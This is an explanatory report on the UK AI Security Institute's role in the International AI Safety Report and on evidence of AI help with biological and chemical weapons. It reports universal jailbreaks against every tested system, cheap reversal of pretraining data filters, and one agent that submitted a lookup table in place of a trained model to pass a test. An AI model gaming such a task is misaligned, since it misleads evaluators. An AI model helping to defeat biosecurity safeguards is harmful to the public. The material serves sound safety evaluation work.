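# The UK AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risk

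## How the UK government supports the report

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Report) is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they bring, and which techniques exist for managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and over a hundred experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. The UK government started the project in November 2023 and still staffs much of its office through a government research body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also tests AI models, including for whether they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and every full edition of the Report has a section on this risk. The UK therefore both supports the review and produces some of the evidence it covers.

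Each edition covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The definition excludes a program that only analyses X-rays, but the Report includes some models trained on scientific data if their abilities are broad enough.

*Dual-use* knowledge and tools serve beneficial purposes but can also be misused to cause harm. Much of ordinary biology and chemistry is dual-use, and in 2024 the Report discussed biological and chemical weapons under the heading "Dual use science risks". *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with AI than with existing resources such as the internet. A researcher can measure it by giving two similar groups the same task, letting only one of them use the AI, and comparing the results. *Marginal risk*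 is the risk that a new tool adds to the risk existing technology already poses. Uplift does not translate directly into marginal risk, because AI could make people much better at one step of a long undertaking while nearly everyone still fails at another step.

### From a summit to a published edition

In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty nations agreed to support an independent international report on the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio rather than a committee to deliver it, so as Chair he still oversees each edition from beginning to end and has ultimate responsibility for it.

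Bengio works with a writing group, most of whose members come from universities and independent research institutes. The group grew from 16 people for the interim edition of May 2024 to more than 30 for the edition of February 2026. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a consolidated draft to senior researchers (including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell), companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers consider all the comments and take them up "where appropriate".

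The governments' panel helped to shape the scope of the interim edition and later gave feedback on the full draft. For the 2026 edition it gave only technical feedback. It had no veto over either edition, so governments have less control over the report than over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. AI companies also comment on the report, which assesses their own products. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of the second. The experts do not always agree. The interim edition has a section for differing views, and the contributors to the January 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

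Each edition has come out in time for an international summit, where ministers could use it.

| Edition | Summit | Experts | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 | A team at AISI, one person from Mila |
| Full, January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 | Eight from AISI, two from Mila |
| Second full, February 2026 | India, February 2026 | Over 100 | Nine from AISI, five from Mila |

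Because the report is timed for a summit, it can miss recent developments. The writing period for the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, therefore added a Chair's note asking people to read the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since".

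By October 2025 the Report's leaders had decided that one edition a year was too slow to keep up with the field. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer, they announced the first Key Update, a shorter publication between editions. The second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, and no later edition or Key Update appears to have come out since.

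### What the UK supplies

AISI and the Report both originated at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute there as the AI Safety Institute and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for the department, renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons. The institute kept the same role in the Report after the renaming.

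The UK government supports the Report chiefly through the Secretariat, the staff who run its production. AISI hosts the Secretariat and shares the work with Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal with which Bengio is affiliated. Mila's share has grown faster than AISI's. Mila's only member of the Secretariat for the interim edition was Benjamin Prud'homme. The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists eight Secretariat members from AISI and five from Mila, and the February 2026 edition lists nine and five. The contact details in the January 2025 edition give some sign of where the staff's job stops. Enquiries about the publication went to a Secretariat mailbox at DSIT, but questions about the content also had to go to the Scientific Lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila.

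The UK also pays for some work done outside government. A notice of 19 May 2025 on Find a Tender (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts, records the award to Mila of a contract to "identify, source and recruit the experts needed to deliver the Report" for 2025 and 2026. Civil servants therefore do not have to pick the scientists themselves, but the choice is not very independent of the Report's Chair, Bengio, because Mila is his own institute.

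The Report's imprint makes it look like a British government paper. In its research series, DSIT numbered the interim edition 2024/009, the first full edition 2025/001 and the second Key Update 2025/042. The interim edition is under Crown copyright, which covers the British government's own works. Since 2025 the notice has read "Crown owned", perhaps because the writers are not civil servants. Ownership gives the government little control over the text's later use, since the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt it with an acknowledgement.

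Like the other participating countries, the UK nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. It chose Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, for the interim edition and Chris Johnson, the Chief Scientific Adviser in DSIT, for the January 2025 edition. With Johnson's nomination, the department that housed the Secretariat and published the Report now also employed the UK's reviewer of the draft, though he was one of more than thirty reviewers. British ministers also have a small ceremonial role, signing a foreword to every edition with a minister from the country holding the summit. Michelle Donelan signed with South Korea's Lee Jong-Ho, Peter Kyle with France's Clara Chappaz, and Kanishka Narayan with India's Ashwini Vaishnaw.

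### The rule of independence

Although the UK government supports the Report, a rule repeated in nearly the same words from edition to edition gives the independent experts who write it, under the Chair's leadership, joint and full discretion over its content. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the UK government for starting the process and for its operational support, and added that it had been important to him that the government agreed the scientists "should have complete independence". He repeated the sentence in January 2025. His 2026 foreword omits it, but that edition still includes the rule in its description of how it was produced.

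A related rule keeps the Report from recommending policies. It sets out evidence and describes techniques for reducing risk, and leaves governments to choose among them. This probably makes it easier to keep so many governments, including China's, on one panel, since none of them receives policy advice from the others' nominees. The Report also carries a disclaimer. In the first two editions, it stated that the Report does not represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual contributor, or even the Chair. In 2026 the wording was softened to "does not necessarily represent".

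The rule covers the report's text, and the contributor lists are consistent with it, since neither full edition has anyone from AISI in its writing group. It does not cover other ties between AISI and the report. AISI hosts the Secretariat and also commented on the interim edition, whose acknowledgements thank it and four other British organisations for comments and feedback. Bengio sits on AISI's advisory board, according to AISI's website. In May 2024 AISI listed the interim edition as the third of its "products", alongside its software for testing models, and wrote that "we published" it. The same passage credits Bengio as chair and describes AISI's role as that of Secretariat, so "product" may just be loose wording. Whether these ties affect the content has to be judged from the report's text and citations.

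### The arrangement in 2026

The Report now looks somewhat less British, though the same bodies commission it and host its Secretariat. The UK government published the January 2025 edition on GOV.UK, its general website. The Report now has its own website, to which the February 2026 edition refers readers for the panel's membership. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025) states that the UK government commissioned the Report and that AISI hosts the Secretariat, and it lists press contacts at both Mila and DSIT.

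*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations that nominated panel members, down from 30. A comparison of the lists shows that the missing nation is the United States, whose nominee for the first two editions was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. On the day of release, *TIME* published an article by Harry Booth headlined "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report". American companies and academics continued to contribute.

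The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. It still covers biological and chemical weapons. The scope was narrowed partly to complement the work of a new UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its domains range from human rights to agriculture. Bengio is one of the panel's two co-chairs, so he now has a leading role in both reviews.

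The largest change on the British side came in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the government. A written statement to Parliament on 21 July moved AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, with practical effect from that day where possible (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), confirms the move and adds that other departments will take over DSIT's functions.

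According to the fact sheet, AISI moves to "the Cabinet Office". The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created in the same reorganisation, houses 10 Downing Street, an AI Taskforce and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. Some reference pages put AISI under this new office, perhaps because the two bodies overlap, but the fact sheet does not support this. On 30 November, AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website, where the footer still describes the institute as part of DSIT.

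The fact sheet doesn't mention the Report, so the consequences for it are less clear. The Secretariat is part of AISI and has presumably moved with it, which would make the Cabinet Office responsible for the British share of the staff. The Secretariat's cost would come out of AISI's budget, which the institute puts at £66 million a year for all its work, including testing. Narayan, who signed the 2026 foreword as a DSIT minister, is still the minister for AI. But DSIT, whose name and series number the Report carried, is being broken up, so the next edition will need a new imprint.

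## What AISI's chemical and biological team tests and has found

AISI says little in public about its chemical and biological team. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists the team's field as "Dual-use Science", meaning the risks from AI systems that are very good at scientific work, and states in a footnote that it will not cover the field in detail. Judging by its publications, the team measures how much help general-purpose models can give with chemistry and biology, including help that someone could misuse, and compares the results with the risk thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. AISI also attacks the companies' safeguards to see how long they hold.

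AISI recruits from industry and university laboratories, and its partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the UK's national security community. Two chemical and biological papers from October 2026 have twelve AISI authors between them. Two of these authors, Jake Pencharz and Timo Flesch, also co-wrote a methods paper in 2024. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte helped design the tasks and marking schemes for that paper.

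### How the tests work

The quickest test is a set of expert-written questions that a model answers. AISI prefers open questions to multiple choice because a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (2024). Answers are between 100 and 400 words long. A second language model marks each one as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and human experts mark a sample to check its marking. AISI gives the model being tested the tools and prompts that help it most, so the scores estimate what a skilled user could get out of it, which may be more than most people would.

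A high score shows that the model knows the field, but not that a person could put its answers to use. Comparisons with human scores can also mislead. When AISI paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. Many such answers in an expert baseline would make it too low, and the models would look better by comparison.

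In a harder test, the model writes a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, a task that would take a human expert several hours. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) describes a scale from 0 to 10 on which a protocol must meet every requirement of one level before it can reach the next. AISI calls a protocol "feasible" if it scores at least 5. A protocol that scores lower lacks something essential and would fail.

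Their worked example is a harmless task, genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide. The automatic marker judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then re-marked a small subset of the "feasible" plans and downgraded more than 70% of them, mostly because the plans did not name a component that the marking scheme required them to name. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may have been too strict on that point. Still, a plan's automatic score means little until people have checked the marker on that particular task. Even a sound plan leaves out the trial and error of laboratory work.

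AISI therefore also asks troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. Some include photographs, because a beginner may not be able to describe what is in the dish. These questions come closer to testing the help a novice would need from an AI system during an experiment, but they don't test whether the novice would notice the problem or could carry out the advice.

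Only a study with people can test how much AI helps them. Human uplift studies compare people working with and without AI, and participants sometimes have weeks to finish. Pencharz and colleagues call these studies the "gold standard". A study that asks participants to write a plan still measures writing, so testing whether they can do the work requires a wet lab, where they handle real materials. AISI has run several uplift studies but finds them too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

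### The results of 2024

AISI published its first results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. AISI's *Fourth progress report* dates the tests to April. AISI tested five language models that were already public, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered over 600 unpublished questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and automating laboratory work. People in the comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web, and could spend up to an hour on each question.

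Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts did. The result for Yellow is less certain than it looks, because the automatic marker was least reliable on partial answers. It almost never passed an answer that human markers had failed, but its agreement with them on partial answers was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 among the humans. Purple beat the experts at proposing approaches to advanced biology problems. In code for laboratory robots, some models used functions that did not exist.

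Later that year AISI tested two models jointly with its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute. The report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list biology as one of four areas and explain that each institute ran its own tests. The published biology results seem to have come only from the American side, judging by a summary from the regulatory news service MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The joint report therefore contains little about what AISI itself learned about the model's abilities in biology. AISI's petunia result for the same model, published two weeks later, is more informative. The second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

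### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's fullest account of its results is its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, but does not name them. In biology, the best models had gone from roughly matching PhD-level experts to clearly outperforming them.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models by 2025 | First model ahead of the experts |
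|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher | Early 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% higher | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting with images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Ahead of the experts | Mid-2025 |

The models' leads are percentages of the experts' scores. A score 60% higher than the experts' 38% is about 61%, so the best model still fell well short of full marks on the biology questions. The same calculation gives a score in the low 80s for troubleshooting. Performance in chemistry was behind biology but catching up quickly.

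Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and now produce in seconds what takes an expert hours. They were weaker at designing plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. AI agents (systems that use software tools and carry out many steps on their own) could find the sequences they needed but struggled to complete a design. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

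The *Trends Report* comes closest to measuring uplift in a study of people without relevant expertise. One group used frontier models to write a protocol for viral recovery, a hard virology task, and the other used only the internet. AISI found that the AI group had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

*AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news story in Transformer, reported this as "almost five times more likely". But odds are successes divided by failures, so odds 4.7 times as high don't make success 4.7 times as likely. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, their odds would have been one to four. Odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. The AI group would be almost five times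 as likely to succeed only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded, and the web version of the *Trends Report* doesn't give either group's success rate.

It doesn't give the number of participants either. If the interval is an ordinary 95% interval on a simple count of successes, its width suggests that each group produced at least 130 or so protocols. One person may have written several, so the number of participants could be much smaller. Whatever the number, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

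Transformer also reported that AISI had tested this capability in a wet lab, which goes further than AISI's own account. The participants wrote instructions, and AISI compared the groups on that written work. AISI tested a selection of protocols in a laboratory to check whether its marking scheme could distinguish workable plans from unworkable ones. It describes these protocols as AI-generated and does not say whether any came from the participants. The study is good evidence that AI helps non-experts plan a difficult procedure, but it provides no evidence on whether they could have carried it out.

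AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It does not report a success rate, the number of participants or a result for a control group. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because the keenest novices may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. AISI said it aimed to publish more of this research. Other researchers have published a randomised trial of novices in a wet lab, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues asked for larger studies of how much AI helps people beyond what the internet already offers.

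Safeguards limit how much of this ability a malicious user can reach. AISI's testers found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, in every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over 7 hours to defeat those of another system released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, biological misuse is among the best-defended categories, and the improvement does not extend to open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and remove the safeguards.

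### What the team published in 2026

AISI planned regular editions of the *Trends Report*, but its blog has not announced a second. In 2026 the blog published evaluations of the hacking abilities of named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but nothing comparable for chemistry and biology. The public scores in those two fields therefore describe models that are at least a year old. AISI's later figures had already superseded the rough parity of May 2024. The leads in the *Trends Report* are best read as a minimum for today's models, and its remarks about what agents cannot do are probably the most out of date.

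The blog has only two posts labelled "Chem-Bio", both dated 26 October 2026. They concern biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers publish a paper about their tool but keep the code private, partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested whether an AI agent could rebuild such a tool from the paper alone. The researchers gave four models the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the paper or just its abstract, with no internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool on one main measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

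All four models roughly matched the simplest tool, a private program for designing molecules. On ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not conclude that the agent built a better tool, since it was working towards that one measure. No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to, but it had submitted a table of known protein structures instead of a trained model.

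The code for the two well-known tools is public, so the models may have seen it in training, and the study found moderate evidence that they had memorised some of it. The models' success on ProteinMPNN may therefore overstate how well they could recreate a tool whose code had never been public. The result for the private program avoids this problem, but nearly every attempt matched the original, so the test was easy. For a simple tool, at least, withholding the code may no longer offer much protection once the paper is published. The experiment also suggests that the *Trends Report*'s description of agents as unable to finish a plasmid design is out of date, although the tasks differ and AISI has published no retest.

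The other October paper tests whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data can safeguard models that anyone can download. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes with and without data on viruses. The models trained without it did worse on viral proteins and almost equally well on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened with size would soon be useless. But further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, and for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing time. Anyone attempting this would still need the data and some skill in machine learning.

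AISI had been more hopeful a year earlier, when it worked with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance* (2025). That study removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of ordinary language models, and the models then withstood long attempts to retrain them. Stephen Casper of AISI said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the resulting model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". Maiwald and colleagues now estimate that undoing such a filter on a language model would cost under 100 dollars if suitable data were available. Filtering still holds up much better than safeguards that developers add after training, but neither study supports relying on it alone.

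### What AISI keeps back

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is reasonable because, to grade a plan for a dangerous procedure, experts have to write a marking scheme listing everything a working plan must contain, and that list would be useful to someone attempting the procedure. The methods paper uses the petunia example because AISI can safely publish the marking criteria for it.

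Secrecy also protects the tests. A company that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, and published questions could end up in training data accidentally. A high score would then reflect memory. When AISI was a few months old, the trade body techUK (2024) reported that AISI would not disclose detailed results and methods because of the risk of manipulation.

These reasons do not explain every omission. Publishing the number of people in the virology study, or the success rate of its internet group, would not help an attacker or a company that wanted to cheat. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how much more likely the AI group was to succeed. In May 2024 AISI wrote that it was setting up an external panel to review its future publications, and that it had given each developer the detailed findings on that developer's model. AISI also shares research with the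 rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, who may know much more about these results than the public does.

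## How the report judges biological and chemical weapons risk

The International AI Safety Report judged this risk to be more serious in 2026 than in 2024, although it has never been able to determine how much more likely AI makes an attack. In May 2024, it found no "clear current threat" from general-purpose AI in biology. By February 2026, it described systems that match or outscore experts on many tests of relevant knowledge.

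| Edition | Judgement on biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | No clear current threat, but future threats are hard to rule out | No assessment, for want of scientific work |
| Full, January 2025 | AI lowers some barriers for novices and experts; the real-world effect is unclear | Joint assessment with biological weapons |
| Key Update, October 2025 | AI could soon help people develop weapons; the evidence is "limited and contested" | No separate assessment |
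| Second full, February 2026 | AI can give detailed, relevant help; the effect on overall risk is very uncertain | Joint assessment, with less evidence than for biology |

The interim edition said AI might help an attacker by giving more people access to expertise and by making more harmful weapons possible. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead organised the evidence by the stages of developing and using a weapon, from planning and acquiring materials, through designing, building and testing, to mass production and release. An attacker has to complete every stage, and makers of ordinary drugs and chemicals follow much the same ones. Language models can help mainly with planning and advice on laboratory work, while biological AI tools, AI agents and robots can help with design and testing.

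### Help with planning

When the interim edition came out, only a few studies had compared people using AI with people using the internet, and the results were mixed. Much of the relevant information was already easy to find because it has many legitimate uses. Even a clear difference between the two groups in a study would have been hard to interpret, since nobody had worked out how much extra information would make someone dangerous.

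The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drew heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1, a model from September 2024. GPT-4, released in 2023, had correctly answered 60–75% of questions relevant to biological weapons, but in several studies people planned no better with language models than with the internet alone. According to the report, evaluators rated o1's plans above those of PhD experts 72% of the time, and the plans included details the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI raised its assessment of biological risk from low to medium.

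The 72% comes from comparing written plans. If o1's plans and the experts' plans had been equally good, o1 would have won about 50% of the comparisons. The score does not measure how much better the winning plans were, or whether any of them would have worked. The number of comparisons is not given. If there were 50, for example, chance could move the score by about 12 percentage points in either direction, which would still leave o1 ahead. The result is good evidence that o1 could write a better plan than an expert. But the comparison did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans, and OpenAI did not test whether the model was useful to novices.

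*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing of Claude Opus 4 would reveal dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help novices make biological weapons, though it had no definitive evidence that they would. Google DeepMind treated the technical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as an early warning sign.

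In May 2024, the lack of clear evidence for uplift supported a fairly reassuring verdict. In 2025, the companies still had no definitive evidence of uplift, but their test results no longer reassured them, so they took precautions. Their safeguards are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they might seem.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary published the day the February 2026 edition came out, describes the preceding year as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". That fairly describes what the models could do on tests, but Bengio and colleagues were much more cautious about the likelihood of an attack.

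### Help in the laboratory

In May 2024, no study had tested whether AI helps malicious actors with practical laboratory work. Experts disagreed about how much AI could help with troubleshooting. They agreed that models able to interpret images and video would be more useful, but nobody had tested this.

The January 2025 edition had better evidence on written instructions. Evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD experts 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. Models' accuracy in spotting errors in laboratory plans also rose, from 57% to 73%. However, o1 often left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, and someone following its instructions could have had a serious accident. No one had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help, so the credibility of the risk remained "an area of substantial debate".

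Later in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of individual experts on questions about troubleshooting virology protocols. The questions drew on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. The result weakened the argument that models can provide only textbook knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" in February 2026. In a study that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4, people using AI without the relevant safeguards did substantially better on harmless stand-ins for the acquisition stage than people using only the internet. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, and most of the effects were not statistically significant. But these studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the results soon became outdated as models improved.

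### Help for experts with design

An expert may need little help with laboratory work but could use AI to design something more harmful than existing weapons. In May 2024, biological AI tools could already redesign proteins and generate new ones, but using the tools took specialist knowledge, and their output needed extensive laboratory testing.

During 2024, the best tools went from 42% to 90% accuracy at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, which include both medicines and chemical weapons. Another tool, EVEscape, predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Vaccine developers could use such predictions to prepare for new variants, but someone could also misuse them to design a weapon. These tools are hard to safeguard because a filter that blocked the dangerous outputs would also block many of the useful ones.

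Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that researchers had used generative AI to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first time anyone had designed a whole genome this way. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs still often fail, so researchers have to make and test many candidates.

The report also cites two surveys of biological AI tools. One found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of these were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both high-risk and open to anyone. These percentages may be based on few tools, since 8 out of 13 would give 61.5%. The survey also counted accessibility as part of a tool's potential for misuse, which partly explains the high proportion of open-source tools in the high-risk group.

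The other survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many of the rest may not need them, since most of the best tools in the first survey did not have high potential for misuse. But some dangerous tools probably have no safeguards.

The line between experts and novices is also becoming less clear, because developers are adding chat interfaces that let people without specialist training operate these tools. There is little research on how much difference this makes.

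### The barriers that remain

Every edition has treated physical work as a major barrier. The January 2025 edition noted that mass production, keeping a product stable and dispersing it had caused failures even in state weapons programmes. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on simulated production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, but OpenAI had not released details of the tests, so it was unclear how well they captured the practical problems. In February 2026, some experts still considered equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures significant obstacles for novices.

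Automation could lower some of these barriers. In May 2024 Bengio and the writing group thought that automated laboratories would cost too much for all but the most advanced malicious actors, and experts were unsure whether methods that worked in chemistry would transfer to living systems. The January 2025 edition described an automated laboratory that completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, which would take 6–12 months by hand. Machine failures still made full automation difficult.

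A more recent example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Turner points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and handled some equipment failures. Its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Users of such a laboratory may need less skill, but only because skilled people have already set it up.

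### The gaps in the evidence

Some of the uncertainty comes from how researchers test models. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report found that a "novice" could be any member of the public in one study and someone with a bachelor's degree in a specific field in another. An "expert" might have a PhD or decades of experience, and some studies defined neither term. A finding that AI helps novices therefore means little without knowing who the novices were. There were also few standard tests, which made it hard to compare models or estimate marginal risk.

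Other gaps would remain even if every researcher used the same definitions. Governments classify much of what they know about malicious actors, and companies withhold results that might help an attacker. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so they often study harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tasks can show whether AI teaches a general skill, but the results may not apply to weapons development.

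Every edition of the Report has given chemical weapons less attention than biological weapons. The interim edition did not assess them. The January 2025 edition warned that risk assessments often concentrated on pandemics and overlooked chemical weapons and toxins, and the February 2026 edition still found less work on chemical risk than on biological risk. Most of the Report's figures come from biology, so its judgement on chemical weapons is weaker than the joint section headings suggest.

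Researchers also usually test one AI tool at a time, whereas an attacker could combine several. That would make the tests underestimate the risk, but they could also overestimate it by leaving out practical difficulties. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear which error is larger. Turner was still examining the gap between test scores and real-world risk in September (*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, 2026).

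### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument that the evidence is too weak. Published in December 2024, a month before the first full edition of the Report, it concluded that current language models and biological AI tools posed no immediate risk. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models and so have an interest in the question. But three authors also belonged to the writing groups of both full editions, so this was not a dispute between the Report's writers and outsiders.

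Their case rests partly on the early uplift studies. One involved no more than twelve students and had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 45 people to plan with or without a language model, and OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with PhDs in biology. Neither study found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, took part in three of the four studies, so the studies were not fully independent.

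Peppin and colleagues also argue that information is only an early part of the process. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is right, better plans would be of little help to anyone else. They therefore want researchers to study the whole chain from the idea to the release of a weapon, and to test how help with information affects the later steps.

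The International AI Safety Report took OpenAI's o1 results as evidence of growing risk because o1 could help experts plan. Peppin and colleagues stressed OpenAI's conclusion that the early versions of o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on skills. The data, which did not include any laboratory work by novices, are compatible with both readings.

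The sceptical case is weakest in what it infers from the missing evidence. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and a lack of proof that AI helps does not show that it is no help. The sceptics accept this for future models and call it irresponsible to dismiss the risk. Their criticism of the studies has held up better than their assessment of the technology, which predates the models of 2025.

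### What the novice trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported the test that both sides had lacked in February 2026, the same month as the Report's second full edition. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modelled a process for making a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Nobody could ask another person for help. A researcher on the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), explained that o3's success against virologists had left it unclear whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

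AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This supports the sceptics' view that test scores and written plans are poor guides to what a novice can do. But each group had only about 76 people, so four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the internet group. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's. A fivefold improvement is therefore unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but AI could have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

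The other results were more favourable to AI. Its users did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures. The same participants produced all of these results, so they are not independent, but they do suggest a modest benefit.

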